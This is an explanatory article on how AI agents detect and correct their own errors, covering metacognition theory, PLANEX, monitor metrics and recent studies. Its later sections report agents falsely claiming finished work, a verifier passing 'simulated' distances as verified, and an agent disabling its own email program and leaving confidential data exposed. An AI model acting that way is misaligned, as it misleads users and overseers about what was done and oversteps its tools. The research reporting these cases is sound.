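# How AI agents monitor their own work to reach a goal and catch their own mistakes

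## What it means for an agent to observe itself

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out and observing the result. Most agents that researchers study today rely on a large language model, a program that learned from huge amounts of text to write what comes next. In an agent, the model writes actions, such as a search query, a line of code or a command to click on a web page. An agent observes itself when it uses information about its own actions, their results, its progress or its internal state to decide what to do next. An agent can often do without this on short tasks, but on long tasks a mistake is more likely to go unnoticed until it is too late to fix.

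### The agent loop

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent of this kind as a model plus a *harness*, ordinary code that wraps around the model. The harness writes each prompt, passes the model's chosen action to a tool, puts the tool's output into the next prompt and goes round again until the task ends.

Suppose a user wants a direct flight from Lisbon to Copenhagen on 14 May. The harness gives the model this goal and the text of an airline's search page. The model reasons and chooses an action, typing "Copenhagen" into the box marked "From". The harness sends the keystrokes and returns the updated page. No error message appears, because Copenhagen is a valid departure city. Each round of reasoning, action and observation is a *step*, and all the steps an agent takes on one task make up a *run* (many papers write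 "trajectory" or "trace"). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a starting state followed by alternating actions and observations, and calls everything up to step t the history at t. A language model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so if the record of past steps omits what the agent typed, the model cannot look back at it.

An agent can use the same text to learn about the world or to check its own work. For example, an agent fills in a search form, and the next page lists flights. The agent is observing the world if it reads the list to find the cheapest flight, but it is observing itself if it sees that every flight leaves from Copenhagen and concludes that it filled in the form wrongly.

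The misplaced city is an *error*, a wrong state or step within a run. Buying the wrong ticket would be a *failure*, meaning that the run does not reach its goal. If the agent repairs the error before paying, the repair adds only a step or two to the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the cause of an error a *fault*, a term borrowed from the engineering of reliable computers. Here the fault might be a misread label on the form.

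### Monitoring and correction

The standard terms for the parts of self-observation come from the psychology of human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, studied how people judge what they have learned and decide what to study next. They split cognition into two levels. The *object-level* does the work, such as searching memory for a name. The *meta-level* holds a model of the object-level and supervises it. *Monitoring* is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and *control* is the flow down, which can start, continue or stop an action. The object-level has no model of the meta-level.

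In the booking agent, finding the wrong city in the "From" box is monitoring, and clearing the box is control. The *monitor* is whatever part of the system judges how the run is going. *Correction*, the kind of control that matters most here, is a change to the course of a run because a monitor raised an alarm.

Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A booking agent whose harness logs the mismatch and carries on would be an example. They also describe control without feedback, which would include a harness that reloads the page every ten steps, whatever the page shows.

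In practice, agents often monitor their work without correcting it effectively. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, nearly all from two systems in which several language-model agents work together. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. No agent acted on that evidence in 60 of them. In 41 the evidence never came up, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued unchanged. One verifying agent remarked that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the wrong state. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form. These runs are good evidence of how correction goes wrong, but they don't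 reliably show how often it does, because the sample excludes runs that a correction rescued.

Correction can also work as designed and still go wrong because the monitoring was bad. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which people studied each item on a list until they were sure they would recall it, then recalled 49% on the test. They had stopped studying too early because they misjudged what they would remember. From results like this, Nelson and Narens concluded that researchers should treat people's reports about their own minds as an optician treats a telescope, as an instrument with distortions to measure. The same approach suits a language model's statements about its own confidence. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) add in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* that models may have usable signals of their own reliability and still fail to use them when choosing actions.

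An agent can also begin monitoring before it has a result. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, criticize most reasoning systems built on language models for producing an answer first and checking it afterwards. They cite evidence that a model which starts badly seldom recovers and loses roughly 20% in accuracy. They propose that a system assess a task's difficulty and pick a strategy before it begins, but they report no experiment, so we don't know whether this extra stage would recover the lost accuracy.

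Researchers wanted machines that could observe themselves long before language models existed. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) treated a program's consciousness of itself as having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. McCarthy argued that a robot will often have to conclude that it cannot answer a question from memory and must get the answer from outside. For example, a booking agent that lacks the passenger's date of birth should ask for it instead of inventing one.

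Soar, a general architecture for intelligent agents that dates from 1983, implements a related idea. When a Soar agent lacks the knowledge to select or apply its next action, it reaches an *impasse*. The architecture then creates a subproblem, to find the missing knowledge, and saves the solution as a rule so that the same impasse does not recur. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) describes impasses, failures and successes as the events that move such an agent from reasoning about its task to reasoning about itself. However, an impasse signals missing or uncertain knowledge, and the booking agent would not have reached one because it chose its box without hesitation and the keystrokes went through.

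### Whose observation counts as self-observation

The "self" in self-observation may be the acting model, which reviews its own steps as it reasons, or a monitor built into the same system. The monitor may be a rule in the harness that counts repeated actions, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, or a second language model that reads the agent's record. All of these count as self-observation if their output affects what the agent does next.

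In many published experiments, a second model monitors the first, and the results do not necessarily apply to a model that monitors itself. The acting model's context contains its own earlier mistakes, which can cause errors in its later output. A second model can start without those mistakes in its context, but if it sees only what the acting model saw, it may misread it in the same way. Wang and colleagues found 29 runs in which a deviation was flagged. The erring agent or the agent directing it raised the flag in 17 of these runs, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in 3. The sections below identify which component did the monitoring in each experiment.

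### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task needs 100 steps, each step goes wrong with probability 1%, and a single error ruins the run. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. If a monitor catches 80% of errors and each caught error is repaired perfectly, the error rate falls to 0.2% per step and the chance of success rises to 0.998^100, or 81.9%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how long a task can get before the success rate drops to a chosen level s. With step accuracy p, the limit is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 347 at 99.8%. On these assumptions, an agent that catches four in five of its errors can complete tasks about five times as long at the same success rate.

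The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success and that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions are doubtful. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that mean step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Sinha and colleagues found by experiment that errors in the conversation history can cause such a decline. They gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, then supplied a word at each turn and asked for the running total, so the task required no planning and no recall from training. The strongest of the models they tested without step-by-step reasoning got nearly every first turn right, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of error. When they planted wrong totals in the history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 the more errors it contained. This happened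 with larger models too, but not with models that reason at length before they answer.

If errors are positively correlated, 36.6% is too low, because for a fixed error rate per step, the errors are concentrated in fewer runs and more runs have none. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues the opposite, that positively correlated errors make failure on long tasks exponentially more likely than independent ones would. Lin and colleagues give a two-step example in which both steps succeed if a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives 25%, but the whole run succeeds 50% of the time. However strong the correlation, the chance of at least one error in T steps cannot exceed T times the error rate per step. When Lin and colleagues measured the dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the product of step accuracies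 underestimated how many runs were still free of error for both models they tested.

The exact chance that every step succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. If the error rate is 1% in runs that have had no errors so far, 36.6% is correct, whatever happens after a first error. Average accuracy late in a run is a poor guide to that figure because it combines runs that are still error-free with runs that have already gone wrong.

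The 81.9% figure is less reliable because it depends on the monitor catching each error before it causes others. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to get a file location from a colleague, Alex Turner, over a company chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Those turns shouldn't be counted as 81 independent errors, because they all followed from one false belief, and one timely check would have saved the run.

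To show how much timing matters, Wang and colleagues model a run as being in one of three states, which are clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% of runs avoid it. The parameters are illustrative, but the gain comes entirely from the recovery rate.

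The 81.9% figure also holds only if corrections never spoil a correct step. If they spoiled about 0.8% of correct steps, the entire gain would vanish.

### Measuring a monitor

*Detection* means noticing that something is wrong, and *localisation* means identifying which step is wrong. The way researchers score detection can be illustrated with an example of 100 steps, 10 of them wrong, and a monitor that raises 17 alarms.

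| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct step | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of wrong steps that the monitor catches, 8 of 10 or 80%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, 8 of 17 or 47%. An alarm on a correct step is a *false alarm*, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that trigger one, 9 of 90 or 10%. If every correct alarm led to a repair and every false alarm to a spoiled step, this monitor would repair 8 steps and spoil 9. Accuracy is misleading here because the monitor classifies 89 of the 100 steps correctly, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 90 correctly.

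Precision depends heavily on how rare errors are. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same but only 1% of steps are wrong, as in the calculation above, precision falls to about 7%, which means roughly twelve in thirteen alarms are false.

Many monitors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the user decides how high the score must be to count as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with each tie counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the monitor in the table gave only two scores, one for alarm and one for no alarm, its AUROC would be 0.85.

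The same measure applies to whole runs, where a bad case is a run that fails. The result then depends on which runs are compared. Wang and colleagues point to failure-prediction data in which almost every pair compared runs of different tasks. A monitor can do well on such pairs by recognising hard tasks, but early in a run it was near chance at separating good from bad attempts at the same task.

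*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the table, 47% of the steps with an alarm and 2.4% of the steps without one are wrong, so a calibrated monitor would assign those two probabilities to its two outputs. If it assigned 90% to every alarm, it would be overconfident, but its AUROC would not change. Lin and colleagues note that a constant estimate equal to the average is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell cases apart. In the table, that estimate would be a 10% chance of error for every step, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

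A monitor can be well calibrated on single steps and still be poorly calibrated on the whole run. In the coin example, a confidence of 50% is right for each step, but the product, 25%, is wrong for the run. Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration for runs directly. For example, of all the runs that a monitor gives a 70% chance of success at step 20, 70% should succeed, and the same should hold at every other step separately. In their experiments, pooling the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

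Locating an error requires deciding whether to look for the step where it entered or the step where it became decisive, since these can differ. Wang and colleagues compared the earliest step that led to the failure with the step that human annotators marked as the decisive mistake. These were the same step in 40 of 88 runs. In another 37, the error had entered earlier, usually as a wrong assumption in a plan or list of facts that a later step acted on.

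## Checking whether each action had its intended effect

The simplest way for an agent to monitor itself is to predict what an action should change, take the action, and compare the result with the prediction. In the flight example, the agent would predict that the form will show Copenhagen as the destination. After it types, the "To" box is still empty, so it catches the error right away, before searching for flights or paying for one.

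### Running a plan with PLANEX

Around 1970, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute programmed a robot to check whether each action had its intended effect. The robot was a wheeled vehicle with a television camera and a bar for pushing boxes, and a program named STRIPS planned its actions. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX, a second program that carried out the plans. PLANEX had to cope with failed actions and with mistakes in the robot's model of the world. Making a new plan after every action would have dealt with both, but Fikes, Hart and Nilsson judged this too slow in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972). STRIPS took more than eight minutes to find one six-action plan.

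STRIPS describes an action by the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts it adds to or deletes from the model. Suppose the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and the goal is to have the box in room 1. The plan has three actions: go to room 2, go to the box, and push the box into room 1. PLANEX works from a *triangle table*, in which each row lists the facts one action needs and each column shows where those facts come from.

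| | True at the start | Added by action 1 | Added by action 2 | Added by action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1: go to room 2 | robot in room 1, door open | | | |
| Action 2: go to the box | box in room 2 | robot in room 2 | | |
| Action 3: push the box into room 1 | door open, box can move | robot in room 2 | robot next to box | |
| Goal | | | | box in room 1 |

The *kernel* of an action is the set of facts that must be true now for the plan to work from that action onwards. The kernel of action 2 contains the facts in its row and every row below it, but only from the columns to the left of "Added by action 2". These four facts are that the box is in room 2, the robot is in room 2, the door is open and the box can move. The kernel leaves out "robot next to box" because action 2 will make that true. The goal row is also a kernel.

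Before each action, PLANEX tests the kernels from the goal backwards and stops at the first one whose facts all hold in the robot's model. If that kernel is the goal, the task is finished. If it belongs to an action, PLANEX carries out that action and tests again. If no kernel holds, PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

Suppose the robot has reached room 2 and sets off for the box, but bumps into an obstacle missing from its model. The kernel of action 3 is false because the robot is not next to the box. The kernel of action 2 is still true, so PLANEX repeats action 2. In a scenario Fikes describes, the robot photographs the obstacle and adds it to the model, so its second attempt takes a different route.

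Suppose instead that the robot comes through the door and happens to stop beside the box. The kernel of action 3 is already true, so the same rule skips action 2 and the robot starts pushing. If somebody has already moved the box to room 1, the robot stops at once. If the door is shut, no kernel holds and STRIPS has to plan again, and in Fikes's scenario it finds a detour through a third room. The new plan only has to make some kernel of the old plan true. PLANEX then returns to the old plan.

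A kernel test ignores changes that don't affect the rest of the plan, such as a different box being moved. It also checks more than the last action's effects. Walking to the box does not require an open door, but the kernel of action 2 includes the door being open because the robot will need that later. If the robot sees the door close behind it, PLANEX replans before the robot walks to the box.

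PLANEX keeps no list of finished steps and chooses each action from the current state of the model. This lets one rule both repeat and skip actions, but PLANEX can't track how many times it has tried an action. If an action keeps failing and the model stays the same, the rule will select it forever. The tests can also give wrong results when the model is wrong. In Fikes's scenario, the model lists a closed door as open, and the robot detects the error only when it reaches the door.

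### The metacognitive loop

An agent can also have expectations about its overall performance. *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) gives the example of a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a contest run by a US defence research agency. The vehicle kept trying to drive through a fence that its sensors could not detect. A check for obstacles therefore found nothing wrong, but checking whether the vehicle was moving forward as expected would have revealed the problem.

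Anderson and Perlis propose a *metacognitive loop* with three stages, which they call note, assess and guide. The system first notes an anomaly, which is any deviation from what it expected. In their implementation, the system stores each expectation among its beliefs as a fact that should hold at a given time, and a rule flags any observation that contradicts it. For example, someone waiting in a restaurant expects a friend at noon, and at noon the friend is not there. The system then assesses the anomaly by comparing it with a list of known types, each with its own possible responses. The friend's absence is a missed appointment, for which the first response is to phone. If no type matches, the system can ask for help, try things at random, postpone the task, give up or ignore the problem. In the guide stage, it carries out the chosen response and checks whether the response is working.

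One of their programs moves trains in response to conversational instructions. A user writes "Send the Boston train to New York", the program moves one of the trains in Boston, and the user replies "No, send the Boston train to New York". An earlier version sent the same train again. With the loop, the program treated the contradiction as a sign that it had picked the wrong train, so it sent another train from Boston, or asked for the train's name if there was no other there.

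They also tested the loop on programs that learn by trial and error which moves bring rewards. In *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006), the learner moved around an 8-by-8 grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. After 10,000 moves the rewards changed abruptly, for example from 10 and −10 to −10 and 10. The researchers tested 22 such changes, running each one 20 times.

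The standard learner did worse after larger changes. It had learned to avoid a corner with a negative reward, so it rarely found out when that reward became positive. Anderson and Perlis report that even a crude monitor helped after large changes. This monitor tracked the size and timing of rewards and made the learner start from scratch after three violated expectations. A more refined monitor chose between doing nothing, exploring more for a while and starting from scratch. It had the best results overall, although it did less well after medium-sized changes.

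Anderson and colleagues point out that strong reactions to small changes can make performance worse. Ignoring the resources needed to run the monitor, they calculate that the loop helps overall when D × V > F × I, where D is the number of correct alarms, V is the average gain from each, F is the number of false alarms and I is the average loss from each. The monitor in the table in the previous section raised 8 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so it would help overall only if the average gain from a correct alarm were more than 9/8 of the average loss from a false one. This kind of monitor also misses a reward that improves in a place the learner avoids, because performance does not drop.

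Noting the anomaly is still hard enough that some current systems leave it to people. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) describes an agent that introduces online students to classmates with similar interests. A language model reads the students' posts and sometimes gets a fact wrong, such as the city where a student lives. When a student complains, a second layer compares the complaint with a description of the agent's tasks, works out which task went wrong and corrects the stored fact. Kim and colleagues tested this on 20 cases built from real student data, most of them with a planted error. The system identified the faulty task and type of error in 15 cases, and in all 15 it also corrected the fact and explained the correction properly. It failed to identify them in the other five, mostly because the complaints were very short.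 The experiment tested assessing and guiding, but not whether the agent could have noticed the errors itself.

### How often to look

PLANEX tests its kernels after every action, but an agent can save time by carrying out several actions before checking the results, for instance when filling in a form. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) calculates how much harm this can do in an extreme case.

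Their tasks consist of N decisions in a row. At each decision, the agent picks one of b options, and the correct option depends on a value stored in the environment. A wrong pick ends the task. After each correct pick, the environment replaces its stored values with new random ones, which the agent sees only if it receives an observation of the environment.

Suppose the agent sees the current values at v of the N decisions. At those it can always choose correctly. At each of the other N − v decisions, every option is equally likely to be correct and nothing in the history helps, so any choice has a 1/b chance. The random values are independent of each other, so the chances multiply:

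P(success) ≤ (1/b)^(N−v) = b^−(N−v)

With six decisions and four options at each, the limits are as follows.

| When the agent looks | Visible decisions (v) | Highest possible chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Before every decision | 6 | 4^0 = 100% |
| Before every second decision | 3 | 4^−3 = 1/64, or 1.6% |
| Only at the start | 1 | 4^−5 = 1/1,024, or 0.1% |

Better memory or reasoning cannot raise these limits, because the missing information is not in anything the agent has seen. Anand and colleagues simulated tasks with eight decisions and four or eight options. A program that made no mistakes of its own finished all the tasks when it looked before every decision, but only 0.29% of them when it looked before every other decision.

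The limits apply only if the changes are hidden. When the environment announced each change, the same program worked out the current values and finished every task after a single look at the start. A program that could store only two of the values finished every task when it looked before each decision, but only 4.64% of tasks when it looked before every second one. Looking often can therefore make up for poor memory, and an agent with good memory can look less often as long as it knows what has changed. If an action fails without an error message, the agent no longer knows what has changed, because its record of the state is wrong from then on.

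The limits also apply only when the agent gets no second try. If the environment rejects a wrong pick, the agent can cross off that option, so it makes at most b − 1 wrong picks per decision. For six decisions with four options each, an allowance of 18 errors guarantees success without another look. But elimination is slow, averaging about 28 attempts instead of 8 in the simulated tasks with eight decisions.

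Most real tasks are easier than the extreme case, because a web page seldom changes at random between two clicks and the agent can often undo a wrong click. The calculation is most relevant when the page may have changed since the agent last read it and the agent can't undo the action, such as a payment.

### Error signals in current agents

An agent needs a result to compare with its prediction, and software often provides one automatically. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) found that agents could recover from some mistakes, especially after informative error messages. It also found that agents often failed because they made up results, such as the names and email addresses of a company's employees. Making up a result doesn't produce an error message that would alert the agent to the mistake.

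The easiest signal to check is a *return code*, a number that a program passes back when it ends, usually zero for success. It covers only the errors the programmer thought to detect, so a command that copies the wrong file still returns zero. If an agent joins several commands into a chain, the command line by default reports only the code of the last one, which can hide an earlier failure. A return code can also cause a false alarm. For example, the search tool grep returns 1 when it finds no match, which may be the result the agent wanted. Web servers use similar codes, and they usually return the code for success even when the page shows that an item is sold out.

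A *test* runs software and compares its output with the expected output, so it can catch a wrong result that triggers no error. It misses mistakes in behavior it does not check. If the agent wrote both the test and the software, both may contain the same misunderstanding, and the test will pass despite the mistake.

The agent can also read the state again after changing it, by opening a file after saving it or reloading a form after sending it. This is the closest to what PLANEX does, and it can reveal failures that produce no error. But the agent has to look in the right place at the right time. A form may display text that the website has not saved, and a slow update can make a successful action look like a failure.

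All these checks depend on the agent having the right intention. If the booking agent thinks the box marked "From" is for the destination, it will predict that the box will contain "Copenhagen", then read the box and find that the prediction was correct. To catch that error, the agent has to compare the form with the user's request instead of with its own last action.

### When the record contradicts the screen

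Even when an agent has checked the result of an action and the model's input contains evidence of failure, that evidence may have little influence on the next decision. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in *decision models*. These models take a description of the situation and a fixed list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing out their reasoning. They are faster and cheaper than models that write text, so some agents use them for small, frequent decisions such as whether to stop or continue.

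The description contains the goal, a record of what the agent has done and the latest observation. The record can be wrong. In one test, researchers gave a language model screen descriptions from before and after an action that had no effect and asked it for a summary. They instructed the model to "be critical", but in 78 of 200 summaries it reported that the action had succeeded. The researchers use the term "claim laundering" for cases where a decision model turns such a claim into a decision.

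In one example, the goal is to turn on Wi-Fi. The record includes a tap on the Wi-Fi switch and a note that the task is complete, but the screen shows that Wi-Fi is off. The decision model gave "stop" a probability of 65%, so the agent would have declared the task done.

To find out which part of the input such decisions depend on, the researchers took 1,235 points at which a step should complete a task or a necessary part of one. They wrote five versions of each, differing only in whether the record lists the action, whether a note claims that it succeeded, and whether the observation shows its effect. The cases came from recorded tasks on Android phones, from ALFWorld, and from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the results for one model, decider-4b. The first three columns show the factor by which each change multiplied the probability of the option that treats the step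 as done, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

| | Observation shows the effect | Record lists the action | Note claims success | Wrong decisions after a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 1.05 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 95% |
| ALFWorld | 3.3 | 13 | 3.6 | 90% |
| WebShop | 1.02 | 41 | 1.07 | 100% |

In WebShop, the page showed whether the agent had selected the required options, such as a size or colour. This information had almost no effect on the decision to buy, while a record of the clicks made buying about 41 times as likely. The researchers tested four decision models in all three settings, and in all 12 combinations of model and setting, some part of the record had a larger average effect than the observation. When a failed step was recorded as successful, the models treated it as done in 53% to 100% of cases.

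More careful wording would solve only part of the problem. With summaries written by the language model, three decision models stopped too early in 77% to 94% of cases after a false summary and in 26% to 48% after an honest one. In the WebShop cases, the record of the agent's clicks was true, but it still had a far larger effect than the page. Removing the record also fails, because it contains information about progress. Without it, the phone model rejected 93% of correct completions.

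The models' activations contained better information than their decisions reflected. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a fact from a model's activations, to tell whether the last step had worked, and tested it on apps, tasks and shopping goals that were not in its training data. On phone cases where the record claimed success, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, while the models' own outputs reached 0.51 to 0.61. In ALFWorld and WebShop the probes scored 1.00, but so did a classifier that read only the text, because failures there leave obvious traces such as "Nothing happens". On phones, over all cases, the text classifier reached 0.59 and the probes 0.77 to 0.80, so the phone results are better evidence that the models had inferred something that their answers did not reflect.

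A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test use, the researchers copied activations from one version of a case into another, one layer at a time, and measured how far the decision moved. In decider-4b, which has 32 layers, copying layer 24 restored 60% of the effect of the observation on phones but only 25% of the effect of the false claim. Copying layer 30 restored 62% of the claim's effect. This suggests that the observation already affects the computation by the middle layers, while the false claim gains most of its influence near the end.

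This led the researchers to a method for catching the error, called EVIGATE. Whenever the model chooses to stop, buy or move on, a probe reads a middle layer and estimates the chance that the last step worked. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent takes the best of the other options instead. The check adds at most 2% to the time per decision. The researchers tested EVIGATE in running agents, making 30% of actions fail silently in ALFWorld and WebShop, and 40% of first attempts fail silently in a phone simulator. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed.

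| | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 77.2 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Asking the model whether the step worked | 83.2 | 61.2 | 7.0 |
| EVIGATE | 82.4 | 61.2 | 13.5 |
| Random vetoes at about the same rate | 77.6 | 58.2 | 4.5 |

In ALFWorld, random vetoes produced most of the improvement, and the remaining difference of 3 points could be due to chance. About four in five of the steps that the check examined there had failed, so trying again was usually right. EVIGATE was clearly better than random vetoes in the other two settings. Asking the model directly worked as well as EVIGATE where failures were easy to see, but it did not help in WebShop.

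EVIGATE has two practical weaknesses. First, it needs training examples from the agent that will use it. A version trained on the constructed cases vetoed 95% of purchases in WebShop, and the success rate fell to 2.5%. Training it on a few hundred examples from the agent itself solved this. Second, the agent must know what to do after a veto. In WebShop it often did something else instead of selecting the missing option, so it made 46 purchases, compared with 78 without the check.

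Training the decision model further can also reduce the bias. After training on phone cases, decider-4b stopped wrongly in 47% of cases with a false claim, down from 91%, but its results in ALFWorld and WebShop did not improve. Training on enough examples from all three settings improved its results in each and reduced its errors in ALFWorld and WebShop to almost zero. The researchers did not test the retrained model in a running agent.

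The researchers created the silent failures in the main experiments, so the results do not show how often such failures occur in normal use. The ordinary language model underlying two of the decision models had the same bias, so the special training that decision models receive is not the cause. All of these models answered in a single pass, and a model that reasons at length before acting might compare the record with the screen more carefully.

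### Reports of work that was never done

An agent can also wrongly tell the user that it has finished. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Advani, which found that in between 45% and 76% of failures on two benchmarks for tool-using agents, the agent reported success but the state of the environment showed otherwise.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that ran for two weeks with their own email accounts, files and command lines. Twenty researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and tried to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task that it had not completed. For example, agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. The study was exploratory, and its participants were looking for failures, so it shows that false reports happen in realistic conditions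 but not how common they are.

One agent had no tool for deleting emails. When a conflict arose over keeping a message confidential, it disabled its whole email program. It lost its own access to email and did not properly verify that the sensitive information was gone. Under the PLANEX rule, a task is finished only when the facts in the goal row hold. Here the relevant fact would have been that nobody could still read the message. To check this, the agent would have had to try opening the message by every route still available.

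These agents could also edit their own memory files, which they consulted in later sessions. A false entry about a deleted message could therefore mislead an agent long after the original mistake, just as false records misled the decision models.

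## Estimating progress towards the goal

An agent's actions can all work as intended without bringing it closer to its goal. For example, a booking agent might open twenty airline pages without an error but never fill in a form. To notice this, the agent needs to estimate its progress on the task.

### Checklists, distances and values

The simplest way to estimate progress is to count the completed subgoals on a checklist. To book the flight, the agent must enter the route and date, select a direct flight, fill in the passenger's details and pay. If it has done two of the four, its progress is 50%. The agent can test each item separately, but a plain checklist ignores the effort each item takes and the order of the items, so paying before selecting the right flight would still count as progress.

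Another measure of progress is the distance to the goal, such as the number of actions that remain. PLANEX provides this number as a by-product. In the three-action plan above, two actions remain if the first kernel that holds belongs to action 2. Without a plan, distance can mislead. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that wants to comment on a web page but has to log in first. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page it wants, so counting the clicks back to that page would show a loss of progress. Counting all the remaining actions would avoid this error, but the agent can do that only if it already knows that it has to log in.

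A third measure is the *value* of a state, V(s), which is the chance that the agent will reach the goal from state s. The state includes the history of the run, because what the agent has learned affects its chances. The progress made by a step from s to s′ is V(s′) − V(s). A step that raises the value from 0.6 to 0.8 scores +0.2, and one that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.3.

Suppose a coding agent has to make ten tests pass. Its first edit makes two more tests pass, but in a way that stops the last two from ever passing, so the agent undoes it. The run looks like this, with invented but plausible values.

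| | Tests passing | V | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 0.50 | |
| Faulty edit | 8 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Undo the edit | 6 | 0.55 | +0.35 |
| Correct edit | 10 | 0.98 | +0.43 |

The checklist score rises after the faulty edit and falls after the undo, while the value falls and then rises. After the undo, the value is slightly higher than at the start because the agent now knows one approach that fails. The changes in value add up to 0.48, the last value minus the first, so an agent can't gain credit by repeatedly breaking and repairing something.

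An easy task can have a value of 0.95 with fifty steps still to go, because value does not measure how much work is left. If the values are exact, the changes in value from a given state average zero over everything that might happen next, so a positive change means that the step went better than this agent's average. An agent that always logs in when it has to therefore gets almost no credit for doing so. Bad luck can also lower the value, for example if the flight sells out between two clicks. Averaging V(s′) over the possible results of an action before subtracting V(s) removes this kind of luck and gives the action's *advantage*. Xi and colleagues assume that an action always has the same result in a given state, so they don't need to average.

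Values can't be observed directly. The obvious way to estimate one is to have the agent finish the task many times from the same state and count the successes, but this takes a lot of computation. Some earlier work labels an action 1 if any attempt after it succeeds and 0 otherwise, which shows whether success is possible but not how likely it is. With the 16 attempts that Xi and colleagues used for comparison, an action that leaves the agent with only a 20% chance of success would be labeled 1 about 97% of the time.

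Xi and colleagues instead trained a language model to predict values from complete runs, using its own predictions at neighbouring steps as part of the target. They also trained it to match the changes between steps. They then used it to guide a search in WebShop, the simulated shop from the previous section. The search kept the eight most promising partial runs at each step and tried eight next actions from each. A small agent succeeded on 76% of the tasks with this guide, compared with 54.5% with a guide trained by assigning each run's outcome to all its steps. This is good evidence that the estimates rank actions well, but the test did not measure their calibration.

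*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) estimates progress without training a separate progress model. It uses the ratio of an action's probability after reinforcement learning to its probability in the original model, and proves that the logarithm of this ratio recovers the action's advantage under optimal behaviour. In the paper's experiments, the ratio achieved a higher AUROC in predicting whether runs would succeed than trained progress models or a language model acting as judge.

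### When the right step seems to lose ground

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded a run in which a correct step looked like a step backwards. The task, from the household simulation ALFWorld, was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the mug in the cabinet cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. The researchers then used JEV, a decision model, to judge whether each action had helped achieve the goal, and varied how much of the run it was given.

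| Action | Run up to the action | With the immediate result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

A monitor working during the run has only the information in the first two columns. Based on those scores, it would have accepted the mistake and flagged the repair. Seeing the immediate result made the score for the mistake less accurate, because the mug really was in the cabinet.

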